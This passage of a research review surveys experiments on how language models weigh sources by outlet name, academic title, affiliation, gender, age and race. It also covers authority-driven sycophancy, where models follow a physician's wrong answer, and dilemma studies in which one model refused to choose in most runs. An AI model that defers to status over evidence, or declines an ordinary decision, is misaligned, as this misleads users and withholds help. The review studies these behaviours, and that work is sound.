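| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |

GPT-6 Sol sided with the source that had the better record every time. Qwen3.5-27B almost always identified that source correctly, yet its choices hardly changed. The comparison with Schuster and colleagues is indirect because they tested older Qwen models, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model prefers a civil registry because it has inferred that the registry is more likely to be right.

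### When the name outweighs the content

With real newspapers, an outlet's name can influence a model more than the article does. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Five models answered a question about the event and cited the articles they used. The researchers measured political lean as follows:

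citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models favored left-leaning outlets in their citations, with scores from 4.97% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.15%. These effects are modest, since a score of 10.64% means that 55.3% of the citations went to left-leaning outlets. Conventional search methods, which rank articles by how well they match the question, scored between −2.84% and 1.64% on the same articles.

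Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the models' lean, and swapping the names between the two articles shifted it by about the same amount again, so the text contributed only a little. Dai and colleagues also report that GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 63.6% of the time from the text. This gap is less striking than it looks because the study based its correct answers on ratings of whole outlets.

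Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and chose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened this preference. Dai and colleagues also tried two instructions to avoid bias, which made the bias worse in nearly all cases.

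These models tended to choose outlets they had ranked higher for journalistic standards in the earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, which is consistent with favouring reputation rather than a political side. But neither study compared left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records for accuracy, so a preference for an outlet could come from its politics, its fame or its reporting.

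Newer models show source preferences too, and these can cost users something. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They worked out which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site. In the reverse case it won 2% of the time. (Both figures are medians.)

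This contrast probably overstates the effect of source names. Song and colleagues identified the preferred sites from the same searches, so a site could count as preferred because its listings were better in ways the requirements didn't capture. Their swapping experiment avoids this problem by exchanging the displayed sources of two equally suitable items while keeping the text fixed. With GPT-5.6-Luna, showing a preferred source instead of a disfavoured one raised an item's chance of selection by 27.0 points for products, 20.1 for hotels and 14.1 for research papers. The effect was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, though not always statistically significant.

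Song and colleagues also tested whether the models were using the source to fill in missing information. When a listing omitted the price, some models reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. The researchers therefore added the same acceptable price to both listings and repeated the test with five models. All five chose the preferred shop less often. In Tulu-3-8B, its share of choices fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, so a large part of that model's preference came from an assumption about price. In Qwen3.5-27B, the share fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. That model may have been inferring something else from the shop's name, such as quality or delivery, or it may have given the name a weight that no further information would remove.

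## How models treat a person's title, affiliation, gender and age

A civil registry records births and an electronics shop sells electronics, so a model may favour their claims because they are likely to be right. A person's gender or age is a much poorer clue to whether they know a stranger's date of birth. If models respond to gender or age anyway, the person's competence is a less convincing explanation.

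In research reviewed by Berger and colleagues in 1980, groups of strangers reproduced outside status differences based on age, sex, race, occupation, education and rank almost as soon as they met. The effect appeared whether or not the attribute was known to be relevant to the task, and it was weaker among people who already knew each other. Most of the studies behind this finding date from the 1950s, so they can't show whether gender and race still have this effect.

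### Titles and seniority

Schuster and colleagues cite two recent studies in which academic titles made people more credible. To see whether models respond the same way, they attributed their two conflicting tables to private individuals, one with an academic title and one without, such as "Prof. Evan Mason" and "Mr. Jared Baker". The two people had the same gender and first names typical of the same age range. Most of the 13 models slightly favoured the person with the title.

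Schuster and colleagues call the effects of titles, gender and age weak, and report their sizes only in charts. They discuss only results that were statistically significant in at least 10 of the 13 models, so these effects exist but are small. Small effects don't show that models differ from people, since rank alone changed the sergeants' stay rate by only .06. A doctorate has no direct bearing on Sarah Kim's date of birth, so here it acts as a diffuse status characteristic.

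Seniority has a clearer effect when models grade a whole piece of work. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They changed one detail about the author at a time without changing the paper. The models rarely gave a paper a higher score when its author was listed as an undergraduate rather than a senior researcher. Small models such as Ministral 8B scored the senior researcher higher on about 6–15% of papers, and four of the other models, including GPT-4o Mini, did so on roughly 25–45% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

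An author with 100 publications at top venues also beat an author with none in 20–50% of comparisons, depending on the model. A publication record is better evidence of competence than a job title, but a reviewer who has the whole paper should need the record less.

A short description of an author can change how a model judges their work. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six models chose the better answer in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, with a line about the author after each answer. The researchers then swapped the two lines and counted how often the verdict changed. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated had one of the stronger effects, yet the models almost never mentioned education when they explained their choices. Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor way to detect this effect.

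In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models judged meaningless but profound-sounding statements more credible when they came from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, whereas people find the scientist more credible.

### Affiliation

Human reviewers seem to favour authors from prestigious universities when they can see who wrote a paper. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities from reviewers lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

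Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested models with eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. They compared the same paper's scores under each pair of universities, and did the same for male and female names. The table shows the results for accepted papers. For example, Gemini gave the higher-ranked university the better score in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%, a difference of 17.8 percentage points. The rest were ties. Every model gave both universities the same score in at least two-thirds of comparisons.

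| Model | Lead of higher-ranked universities | Lead of male names (authors at MIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 17.8 points | 2.2 points |
| QwQ 32B | 12.9 | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9.1 | −2.2 |
| Mistral Small | 8.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.8 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 1.4 |

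All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, including on rejected papers. This preference can change a decision. Of the papers the conference had accepted, QwQ 32B rejected 7.9% when the listed university was lower-ranked and 3.2% when it was highly ranked.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also argue that the models are more biased than their scores suggest. Besides the whole-number score, they calculated an expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probability. In Ministral 8B, the higher-ranked university won 4.3% of comparisons on the whole-number score but 68.6% on the expected score. Most of this increase comes from breaking ties. Without ties, the higher-ranked university won 74% of comparisons on the whole-number score and 72% on the expected score. The expected score is more sensitive, but it doesn't show a stronger bias in this model.

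The universities also differed in more than prestige. The researchers matched authors' names to the university's country, so replacing Carnegie Mellon with the University of Lagos also changed the author's apparent nationality. Nationality alone may matter, since Germani and Spitale at the University of Zurich found that it can shift a model's evaluation of a text. One of Gemini's reviews treated Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources, which is as much a guess about the country or the university's budget as about the university's reputation.

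Howell and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing Harvard and Stanford with two less prestigious public universities in the same states. They gave GPT-4o Mini ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, each with a single author. They combined 40 names with the four universities and ran every combination 50 times with each of five prompts. Including versions with no author, this produced 402,500 responses.

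The less prestigious universities lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty ranged from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences. As reviewer, the model also recommended rejection slightly more often, 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, but the difference is barely significant (p = .045). Published papers are rarely close to rejection, so the same penalty could change more decisions on weaker papers.

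Howell and colleagues call this bias because the paper is identical whichever university appears on it. The affiliations were uninformative only because the researchers had assigned them at random, which the model could not know. In real submissions, a university's name might carry some information about things a reviewer can't check, such as whether the authors ran an experiment properly. The experiment shows that the model uses the name, but not whether a 1% penalty is too large.

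### Gender

The evidence on how gender affects people's judgments is mixed. Schuster and colleagues cite studies from 2008 and 2025 in which people found men more credible than women. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. Both results could be right, because reviewers have a whole paper to judge and so have less reason to rely on gender. The journal data are observational, so differences between the papers men and women submitted could hide a bias.

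When Schuster and colleagues attributed the conflicting tables to a man and a woman of similar age, most models slightly favoured the woman. The human studies their paper cites found the opposite.

In the peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, five of the nine models in the table leaned towards women and four towards men. Mistral Small favoured women for both accepted and rejected papers, whether the author was at MIT or at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B favoured men in all four cases. But the gender Ministral 8B favoured changed between the two universities, as we would expect if its differences were mostly noise.

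Both peer-review studies tested GPT-4o Mini. It leaned towards women in all four of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparisons, but in the study by Howell and colleagues it scored women 0.2% lower when acting as editor. The studies agree about prestige in this model but not about gender, so its gender effect probably depends on the papers, names or prompts rather than reflecting a general ranking of men and women.

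Howell and colleagues found one larger gender effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. If gender and affiliation combined as in the 1977 model of expectation states, the gender gap would be the same at both kinds of university. The result is weak evidence against that way of combining cues, because it comes from one language model and ten papers, and the gender gap wasn't significant at either kind of university on its own.

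Expectation states theory also gives a reason to expect weak effects when a model sees only one author. According to Berger and colleagues, an attribute that people don't already connect with the task matters only if it distinguishes the people involved, and a single author has no one to be distinguished from. This can't explain Schuster and colleagues' result, though, because their prompts set a man directly against a woman.

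### Age and race

Early studies of groups found that age affected influence, but research on how credible people find older and younger sources has had mixed results. Schuster and colleagues compared sources aged 18–25, 40–55 and 65–80. Most models gave the youngest the least weight, while the order of the other two groups depended on the model. An appendix describes the young as least credible for every model, but this contradicts the main text, which names two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, that preferred young people to old.

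Both of those models reversed their preference when Schuster and colleagues asked which person was more credible without presenting conflicting facts. Reversals also occurred with other attributes and types of source. Across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, asking directly produced a significant preference in the opposite direction 38 times and a significantly stronger preference in the same direction 139 times. Asking models which sources are more credible is therefore not a reliable way to find out which claims they accept.

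With race, counting only the cases in which a model judges a source can mislead. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* varied the description of a person who reports the colour of a chip, and ran 30 sessions per description with each of ten model configurations. GPT-5.6-luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, showed the largest gap at high reasoning effort. It set the report aside as worthless in 46% of sessions when the reporter was Black and in 9% when the reporter was white.

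When the same model did judge a reporter, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable (.85) than white reporters (.81). If each report it set aside is counted as .50, the averages over all sessions were .69 for Black reporters and .78 for white reporters. Analysing only the sessions with a judgement would show a small advantage for Black reporters, although their reports counted for less overall.

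High occupational status seems to have reduced this gap. The model set aside 27% of reports from Black male professors and 10% from white male professors, and the overall averages were equal, at .77. In the paper's opening example, a model set aside 77% of reports from a Black boy at elementary school and 17% from a white boy. But professors and schoolboys differ in age as well as status, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

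By contrast, Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable than white ones (.91 and .86 at high effort). The larger OpenAI model set aside reports from white reporters somewhat more often. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini's reviews differed by at most 0.3% by race. These results show no common racial ordering, though a single model can still discard far more of one group's reports.

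### Believing someone and judging them favourably

A model can stereotype a person without giving their claims less weight. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the names, fields and universities from their peer-review test. It gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Among full-time teaching staff in the United States, the figures were 53.7% and 40.8%, so the model exaggerated a real gap. But an author's gender changed the quality score in GPT-4o Mini's reviews by no more than 0.3%.

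The CVs measure which details a model fills in about a person when they aren't given. Source preference measures credibility, which is a different outcome. In expectation states theory, assumptions about a person can affect their credibility, but they don't have to. The CVs also came from a different model, so they don't show that GPT-4o Mini has the stereotype but doesn't apply it when choosing between sources.

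Blame is another separate outcome. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each conflict, varying the gender of the narrator and the other person, and asked four models for a verdict. Changing one person's gender changed 5–19% of verdicts, and 64–73% of those changes favoured women. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

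The narrator is the only witness in these stories, so greater trust in women could lead a model to excuse female narrators more often. All four models did this, but the other person's gender had a much larger effect. Models blamed the narrator more when the same behaviour affected a woman. She gave no account of her own, so this effect can't come from believing her testimony and probably reflects sympathy or protectiveness.

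Research on pain treatment is more directly relevant to credibility, because doctors have to decide how seriously to take a patient's distress. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. They gave medical cases to 24 configurations of 17 models, varying the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in rated pain was statistically equivalent to zero, using a margin of one point on a ten-point scale.

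This is strong evidence against a large bias in pain ratings, but weaker evidence against one in treatment. In the first of the two studies, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Most of the prompts also described the patient's behavior and didn't include the patient's own pain rating, so they didn't test how much weight models give to men's and women's reports of their own pain.

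### Too little bias in the text, or too much correction?

One possible reason for the weak gender effects is that pretraining text contains little to suggest that men's claims are more often true. Another is that models learn to favor men's claims, and post-training then suppresses this preference or overcorrects until they favor women's.

The CVs count against a simple version of the first explanation, because they show that GPT-4.1-nano has learned to associate men with more senior careers. But text could contain that association without containing many cases in which a man and a woman disagree and the man turns out to be right. The effect could also vary by subject. If models trusted men more about engines and women more about nursing, the two effects would largely cancel in an average over many subjects.

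Most of Schuster and colleagues' models preferred women, whereas we would expect no preference if the text were unbiased. One explanation is overcorrection. Another comes from the research on human attitudes that Sharma and colleagues draw on, in which people judge women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities but associate competence more with men. Because a source needs to be honest as well as competent, a model could learn from ordinary text to trust women slightly more, at least on questions that need no special skill, such as someone's date of birth.

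Some evidence does point to post-training. Young and Matthews tested newer models on 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older test on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated patients differently by race and gender. Those two models predate the kind of post-training that is now standard. The newer models showed no such differences, but they also differ in size and training data, and the prompts were different.

Howell and colleagues point out that developers train models to avoid demographic bias but not to ignore prestige, which would explain why the prestige effect is more consistent than the demographic ones. This is plausible, but the difference could also come from the web text that models learn from, which is full of university rankings and has nothing similar for men and women.

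The models' explanations make it more likely that post-training affects how they treat race. When the OpenAI models in the chip experiment set aside a report from a "Black" participant, 65% of their explanations mentioned race as something they shouldn't use. In Spanish, none of the explanations did this for the word *negro*, but 70% did for *afrodescendiente*. A response that depends this much on the choice of word looks more like a learned rule about sensitive terms than a belief about who is reliable. Such a rule doesn't explain every case, since GPT-5.6-luna set aside 67% of reports from an "Indigenous" participant and rarely mentioned identity when it did.

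Two tests have looked for bias that post-training might have hidden. If post-training taught a model to be careful only when a prompt states a person's race or sex, the bias should reappear when the prompt gives only a name. Young and Matthews tried both kinds of prompt and found no reliable difference with either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' expected scores might have revealed a preference for men that the final scores hid, but they showed little sign of it, favouring women in 17 of 28 comparisons. Neither test can rule out that post-training changed the models more deeply, because both used models that had already been through it.

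A better test would compare versions of one model from before and after post-training. Schuster and colleagues' method suits this well because it needs only the probabilities of two answers, which a model can give before it has learned to hold a conversation. If post-training suppresses a preference for men, the earlier version should favour men and the later one should do so less or favour women. If the training text doesn't rank men above women, neither version should favour men. If the earlier version already favours women, that preference came from the training text, and post-training had no preference for men to overcorrect. Testing subjects separately would also show whether a small average effect hides larger effects in opposite directions.

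## What happens when status and evidence point different ways

Schuster and colleagues made their conflicting claims equally plausible, so the evidence did not favor either source. Often, though, the evidence favors the lower-status source. A student may have the better argument, or a professor may be plainly wrong. A listener could then rely on status alone, on evidence alone, or on both.

### When people get mixed signals

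Most experiments suggest that people take both status and evidence into account. In experiments by Zelditch and colleagues (1975) and by Webster and Driskell (1978), education and race still had some influence even when ability pointed the other way.

Freese and Cohen's *Eliminating the effects of a status characteristic* (1972, published as an article in 1973) reached the opposite conclusion. Participants differed from their partners on two specific skills with no stated link to the task. Some also differed in age, with the less skilled person having the higher-status age. Participants had the same influence whether or not they differed in age, so information about ability seemed to have displaced age altogether.

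In 1980 Berger and colleagues could not explain this. Webster and Driskell had copied part of Freese and Cohen's design but used race instead of age, so perhaps age is a weaker status characteristic. But in another experiment, in 1974, Freese found that age did have an effect when it conflicted with skills. The effect shrank as participants learned about more people whose age and skills conflicted. We would expect this gradual decline if people combine cues.

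The more likely explanation is a suspected misprint, which Balkwell corrected before fitting the adding rule. In a 2014 note on Freese and Cohen's report, Webster records Balkwell's conclusion that the data, when properly classified, show people combining cues. Webster and Balkwell both favor that view, but the other experiments support it. However, Berger and colleagues suggest that people combine cues because the task pushes them to use everything they know, so people under less pressure might ignore some of it.

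If models combine cues in the same way, they will be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with an impressive name, and good evidence against the answer will reduce this effect without removing it.

### Wrong answers from impressive sources

Researchers who study language models use the term "authority bias" for undue reliance on a source's standing. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, defines it as using a credential in place of evidence. A warning from a "leading nutrition expert" would count if it came with no data, but not if the expert were reporting the results of a study.

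Early work on this looked at models used as judges, which rate or compare other texts. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of such judges. Chen and colleagues (2024) found both human and model judges susceptible to bias, and Ye and colleagues list authority among the biases of model judges. Marioriyad and colleagues found that labelling an answer as an expert's consistently helped it most with the judges they tested, followed by labelling it as a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's.

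Jinadu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a more everyday task. Each model received a research question and ten computer-science papers, and recommended one. The researchers then swapped the venues, citation counts, affiliations and authors' citation records between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, but not the titles or abstracts. The recommendation changed 39% of the time. Giving middling papers elite details instead changed it 22% of the time. Some of this is noise, because at default settings a model can answer the same prompt differently, but noise alone wouldn't make the changes tend to favour the more prestigious paper.

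In a pilot with three small models, a paper's venue had the most influence (35% of the total weight) and its authors' affiliations had almost none (3%). University names did affect the peer reviews described earlier, but those models weren't given a venue or citation count. A diffuse cue such as affiliation may matter less when the model also has a cue more closely tied to the quality of the work, though the two sets of experiments also used different models.

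Exam questions have right answers, whereas nobody can say for certain which paper a model should recommend. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line stating which answer a person of a given rank thought was right. The table shows how this changed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical licensing questions. Without the added line, the model got 54.3% of them right.

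| Who endorsed an answer | Change if the answer was right | Change if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The other models mostly showed a similar gradient. The model lost 36 points when the physician was wrong but gained 38 when the physician was right. On these figures, a physician's opinion improves the model's accuracy as long as the physician is right more than 48% of the time, as most physicians surely are on licensing questions.

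The behavior in the top row is harder to justify. The model and two Gemma models did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. They seem to have treated the student's choice as evidence against that answer, which makes sense only if first-year students do worse than guessing.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which normally work through a problem before answering, are about as susceptible as other models. But the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so these models could not reason first.

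### Where the endorsement takes effect

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used the same four medical ranks to study what happens inside a model. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy.) It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the endorsed answer was always wrong. A physician's endorsement lowered accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, and endorsements from lower ranks lowered it less.

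A language model processes text in a series of layers. A technique called the logit lens estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer. In Gemma, the physician's endorsement made almost no difference to these estimates until layer 28, where the probability of the right answer collapsed and that of the endorsed answer jumped.

Joswin and colleagues argue that the endorsement erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. Using questions without an endorsement, they trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. On questions where the physician's endorsement had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

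This doesn't establish that the knowledge was erased. Without an endorsement, the model usually chooses the right answer, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's choice rather than the correct answer. They would then fail whenever the choice changed, even if the model still had the knowledge in some other form. One of the paper's examples suggests it did. Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient, worked out the correct urine values, and then picked the physician's option, which contradicted them.

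Joswin and colleagues didn't find a general "trust this source" signal inside the model, though we might expect one because a diffuse status characteristic affects expectations in many subjects. They measured how the physician's endorsement changed the model's internal activity on each question. When they added that change to the model's activity on the same question without the endorsement, 63–82% of answers switched to the endorsed letter. Adding the average change across all questions switched at most 7%, no better than a random change.

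Mammen and colleagues, an overlapping team, did find something more general. They averaged the difference in a model's activity between answers written in an expert's style and the same answers in a novice's style. Subtracting this average made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. The two results may be compatible. Joswin and colleagues averaged over endorsements of different answer letters, so any push towards a particular letter could have cancelled out. They also intervened at the layer where the endorsed answer took over, whereas the style difference worked best in the middle layers.

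Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, report that claims of expertise by users had no effect on whether models agreed with a user's wrong opinion. Opinions that began "I believe" had more influence than those that began "They believe". If a model already tends to agree with its user, claiming expertise may add little.

The position of the claim in the prompt may also matter. According to Joswin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues put the expert's claim before the question instead of after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end, without changing the wording, made all five models tested follow it more often, by up to 9.9 points.

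### Credentials from the wrong field

A physician's opinion on a medical question is evidence, so we can't learn much about deference to status alone from whether a model accepts it. A better test would use an impressive credential unrelated to the question. *BAIT* includes such credentials in its definition of authority bias, but it tests whether models can spot the technique, not whether they are swayed by it.

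The algebra questions in the study by Mammen and colleagues come a little closer, because the expert was a "Professor" with no subject given. Gemma-2-9B lost 15.7 points after a professor's wrong answer and 2.0 after a high-school student's. DeepSeek-R1 hardly distinguished between them, losing 22.8 and 20.9 points when they were wrong and gaining 59.1 and 55.9 when they were right. It got only 27.6% of these questions right unaided, so it may have followed anyone who offered an answer. Even in Gemma's case the title is relevant, since professors of any subject are probably better at algebra than the average high-school student.

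Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false statements with citations. Half of the citations came from the wrong field, such as a medical journal cited on a point of law. In most comparisons, these led to more errors than citations from the right field, though they should have had less effect if the models discounted irrelevant sources. On legal statements, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors 35.7% of the time with citations from other fields and 7.0% with legal ones. The field of the citation made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 overall.

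However, more errors do not necessarily mean more deference. Invented citations made every model less accurate on *true* statements, by 3.2 to 22.3 points, although deference should have made the models accept these statements more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, invented citations also reduced errors on false statements. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any statement that came with an invented citation. A citation from the wrong field may make rejection even more likely, which would explain the extra errors without any deference to status.

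Khurana and colleagues found that the prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference in any of the seven models, whereas venue mattered most in the pilot by Jinadu and colleagues. This may be because the models in the pilot compared ten papers side by side, while each prompt in the Khurana study had only one citation.

Khan and colleagues found that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had no advantage in computer vision, which also suggests that models take a source's field into account. No experiment has yet had a physician, an eminent lawyer and a person with no title endorse the same wrong answer to a medical question. If the lawyer influenced a model more than the untitled person did, the model would be treating professional standing as a diffuse status characteristic.

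### The last sleeping bag

The experiments so far mostly measure how strongly a cue affects a model's choice. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asks whether that strength is fixed. In August 2026 Lee tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, running each model 200 times in each condition.

To choose occupations for the experiments, Lee asked the models to rank ten people by their suitability to help review incoming reports and judge their reliability. Each model did this 100 times. The averages below come from the six resulting rankings.

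| Occupation | Average position | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 1.5 | 1–2 |
| Professor | 2.0 | 1–5 |
| Police officer | 3.2 | 2–5 |
| Surgeon | 3.7 | 3–4 |
| Nurse | 4.7 | 4–5 |
| Soldier | 6.7 | 6–8 |
| Firefighter | 7.0 | 6–8 |
| Student | 7.7 | 6–10 |
| Salesman | 9.0 | 8–10 |
| Painter | 9.7 | 9–10 |

All six models rank the same five occupations highest. Lee calls this a ranking of social authority, but it probably also reflects competence. Prosecutors and police officers assess evidence as part of their jobs, which would explain why surgeons rank below them.

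In the main experiment, two injured people have one sleeping bag after a disaster, and the model must decide who gets it. Alex has a stiff hand and Riley has a ringing ear. In some conditions, the prompt describes Alex as a surgeon and Riley as a nurse. In some, Alex also mentions having a medical report. The table shows the results for the two models in which these cues interacted.

| What the prompt included | Claude: Alex / Riley / refused | Llama: Alex / Riley / refused |
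|---|---|---|
| Neither | 161 / 0 / 39 | 198 / 2 / 0 |
| Occupations | 197 / 3 / 0 | 33 / 167 / 0 |
| Medical report | 2 / 4 / 194 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Both | 139 / 17 / 44 | 2 / 198 / 0 |

If the report had a fixed weight, it would multiply the odds of Alex getting the sleeping bag by the same factor whether or not the prompt gave occupations. With occupations in the prompt, the report cut those odds about twentyfold, from 33 to 167 down to 2 to 198. The same cut without occupations would have left Alex with the sleeping bag in about 167 of the 200 runs, but Llama gave it to Alex in all 200.

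In Claude the difference was reversed. The report cut Alex's odds about 400-fold without occupations, counting refusals as runs in which Alex got nothing, but only about 29-fold with occupations. Both interactions were statistically significant. The results for GPT, Grok and Qwen were compatible with fixed weights, and Gemini chose Alex every time, so Lee could not test it.

Claude's result mainly reflects whether it answered. When the prompt included the medical report but no occupations, Claude refused to choose in 194 of 200 runs. Adding the occupations reduced refusals in Grok too, from 85 to 0, and in GPT, from 59 to 18. Many studies analyse only the runs in which a model makes a choice. Doing that for Claude would reverse the sign of the interaction, but one condition would contain only six decisions. Lee is right to count the refusals, because the cues affect which runs would be excluded.

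An interaction alone is consistent with expectation states theory, since in the 1977 model each extra cue on the same side adds less than it would alone. But in that model a cue in someone's favour can't make things worse for them, and the favourable report did make things worse for Llama's surgeon.

The report may not have been in the surgeon's favour, though. A confirmed hand injury could make a surgeon less useful than a nurse after a disaster, and Llama may have given the sleeping bag to whoever could help more people. In another condition, without a report, it chose a head nurse with a stiff hand over a student nurse in all 200 runs, so it wasn't simply picking the lower-ranked person.

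Lee also had Alex and Riley blame each other for their injuries. The accusations were symmetrical, so they should have made no difference if each cue had a fixed weight, but Gemini chose Alex 146 times, down from 200. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than the interaction in Llama, because the accusations may just have made the models less certain. That would move the results towards an even split without changing the weight of any cue.

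### A professor, a student and a medical report

Lee's other scenarios are about blame and protection. In one, a surgeon and a painter have the same eye injury and accuse each other. Without the occupations, all six models blamed the two equally every time. When the occupations were included, Grok blamed the painter in 193 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146, while the other three models almost never blamed one person more than the other. According to Lee, the models that blamed the painter relied on a story in which a painter might swing a brush and a surgeon has steady hands.

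Another dispute is between the owners of a cat and a dog. When the cat's owner was a police officer and the dog's owner a prosecutor, Llama blamed the dog's owner in 7 runs, down from 128 without the job titles. All six models had ranked prosecutors above police officers, so their rankings predict this shift in the prosecutor's favour, although Lee argues that two figures of authority should cancel out.

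The last scenario is a five-turn dispute in which a professor and a student each claim that the other struck first. One has a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claims a broken foot but has no documents. Lee recorded whether each model gave advice on protection to one or both of them, and then swapped their roles. Gemini and Grok nearly always advised both. The table shows the results for the other four models.

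| Model | Student has the report: student only / professor only / both | Professor has the report: student only / professor only / both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 61 / 0 / 139 | 2 / 95 / 103 |
| GPT | 130 / 0 / 63 | 0 / 3 / 196 |
| Llama | 50 / 2 / 148 | 10 / 0 / 190 |
| Qwen | 144 / 1 / 55 | 2 / 44 / 154 |

GPT usually protected a student alone when the student had the report, but it almost never protected a professor alone when the professor had the same report. Lee concludes that the effect of a document reverses depending on who holds it.

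The models could also produce this pattern by giving a fixed weight to having the report and another to being a student, since students are more vulnerable. A student with the report then has two advantages. If the professor has the report, each side has one advantage, they roughly cancel, and the model advises both. In all four models, giving the report to the professor moved the balance of one-sided advice towards the professor, so there is no sign that the report worked against its holder. To test this explanation, Lee would need a version of the dispute in which nobody has a report.

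The report also always came with the bruise, as Lee acknowledges, so the models may have been responding to a visible injury rather than the document. In the sleeping-bag experiment, Alex always had the hand injury and the higher-ranking job, as well as the report when there was one. Two hundred runs of one prompt show how consistently a model responds to that wording, but provide little evidence of how it would respond to a different story.

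Lee coded all the responses alone. A rule-based automated check matched Lee's coding every time, but that can't show whether another person would have coded the responses the same way.

The case against fixed weights therefore rests mostly on Llama's choices and Claude's refusals in a single story. Neither the choices nor the refusals are judgements about whose claim is true. A model could believe Alex and Riley equally and still give the sleeping bag to whoever seems to need it more or seems more useful to others.

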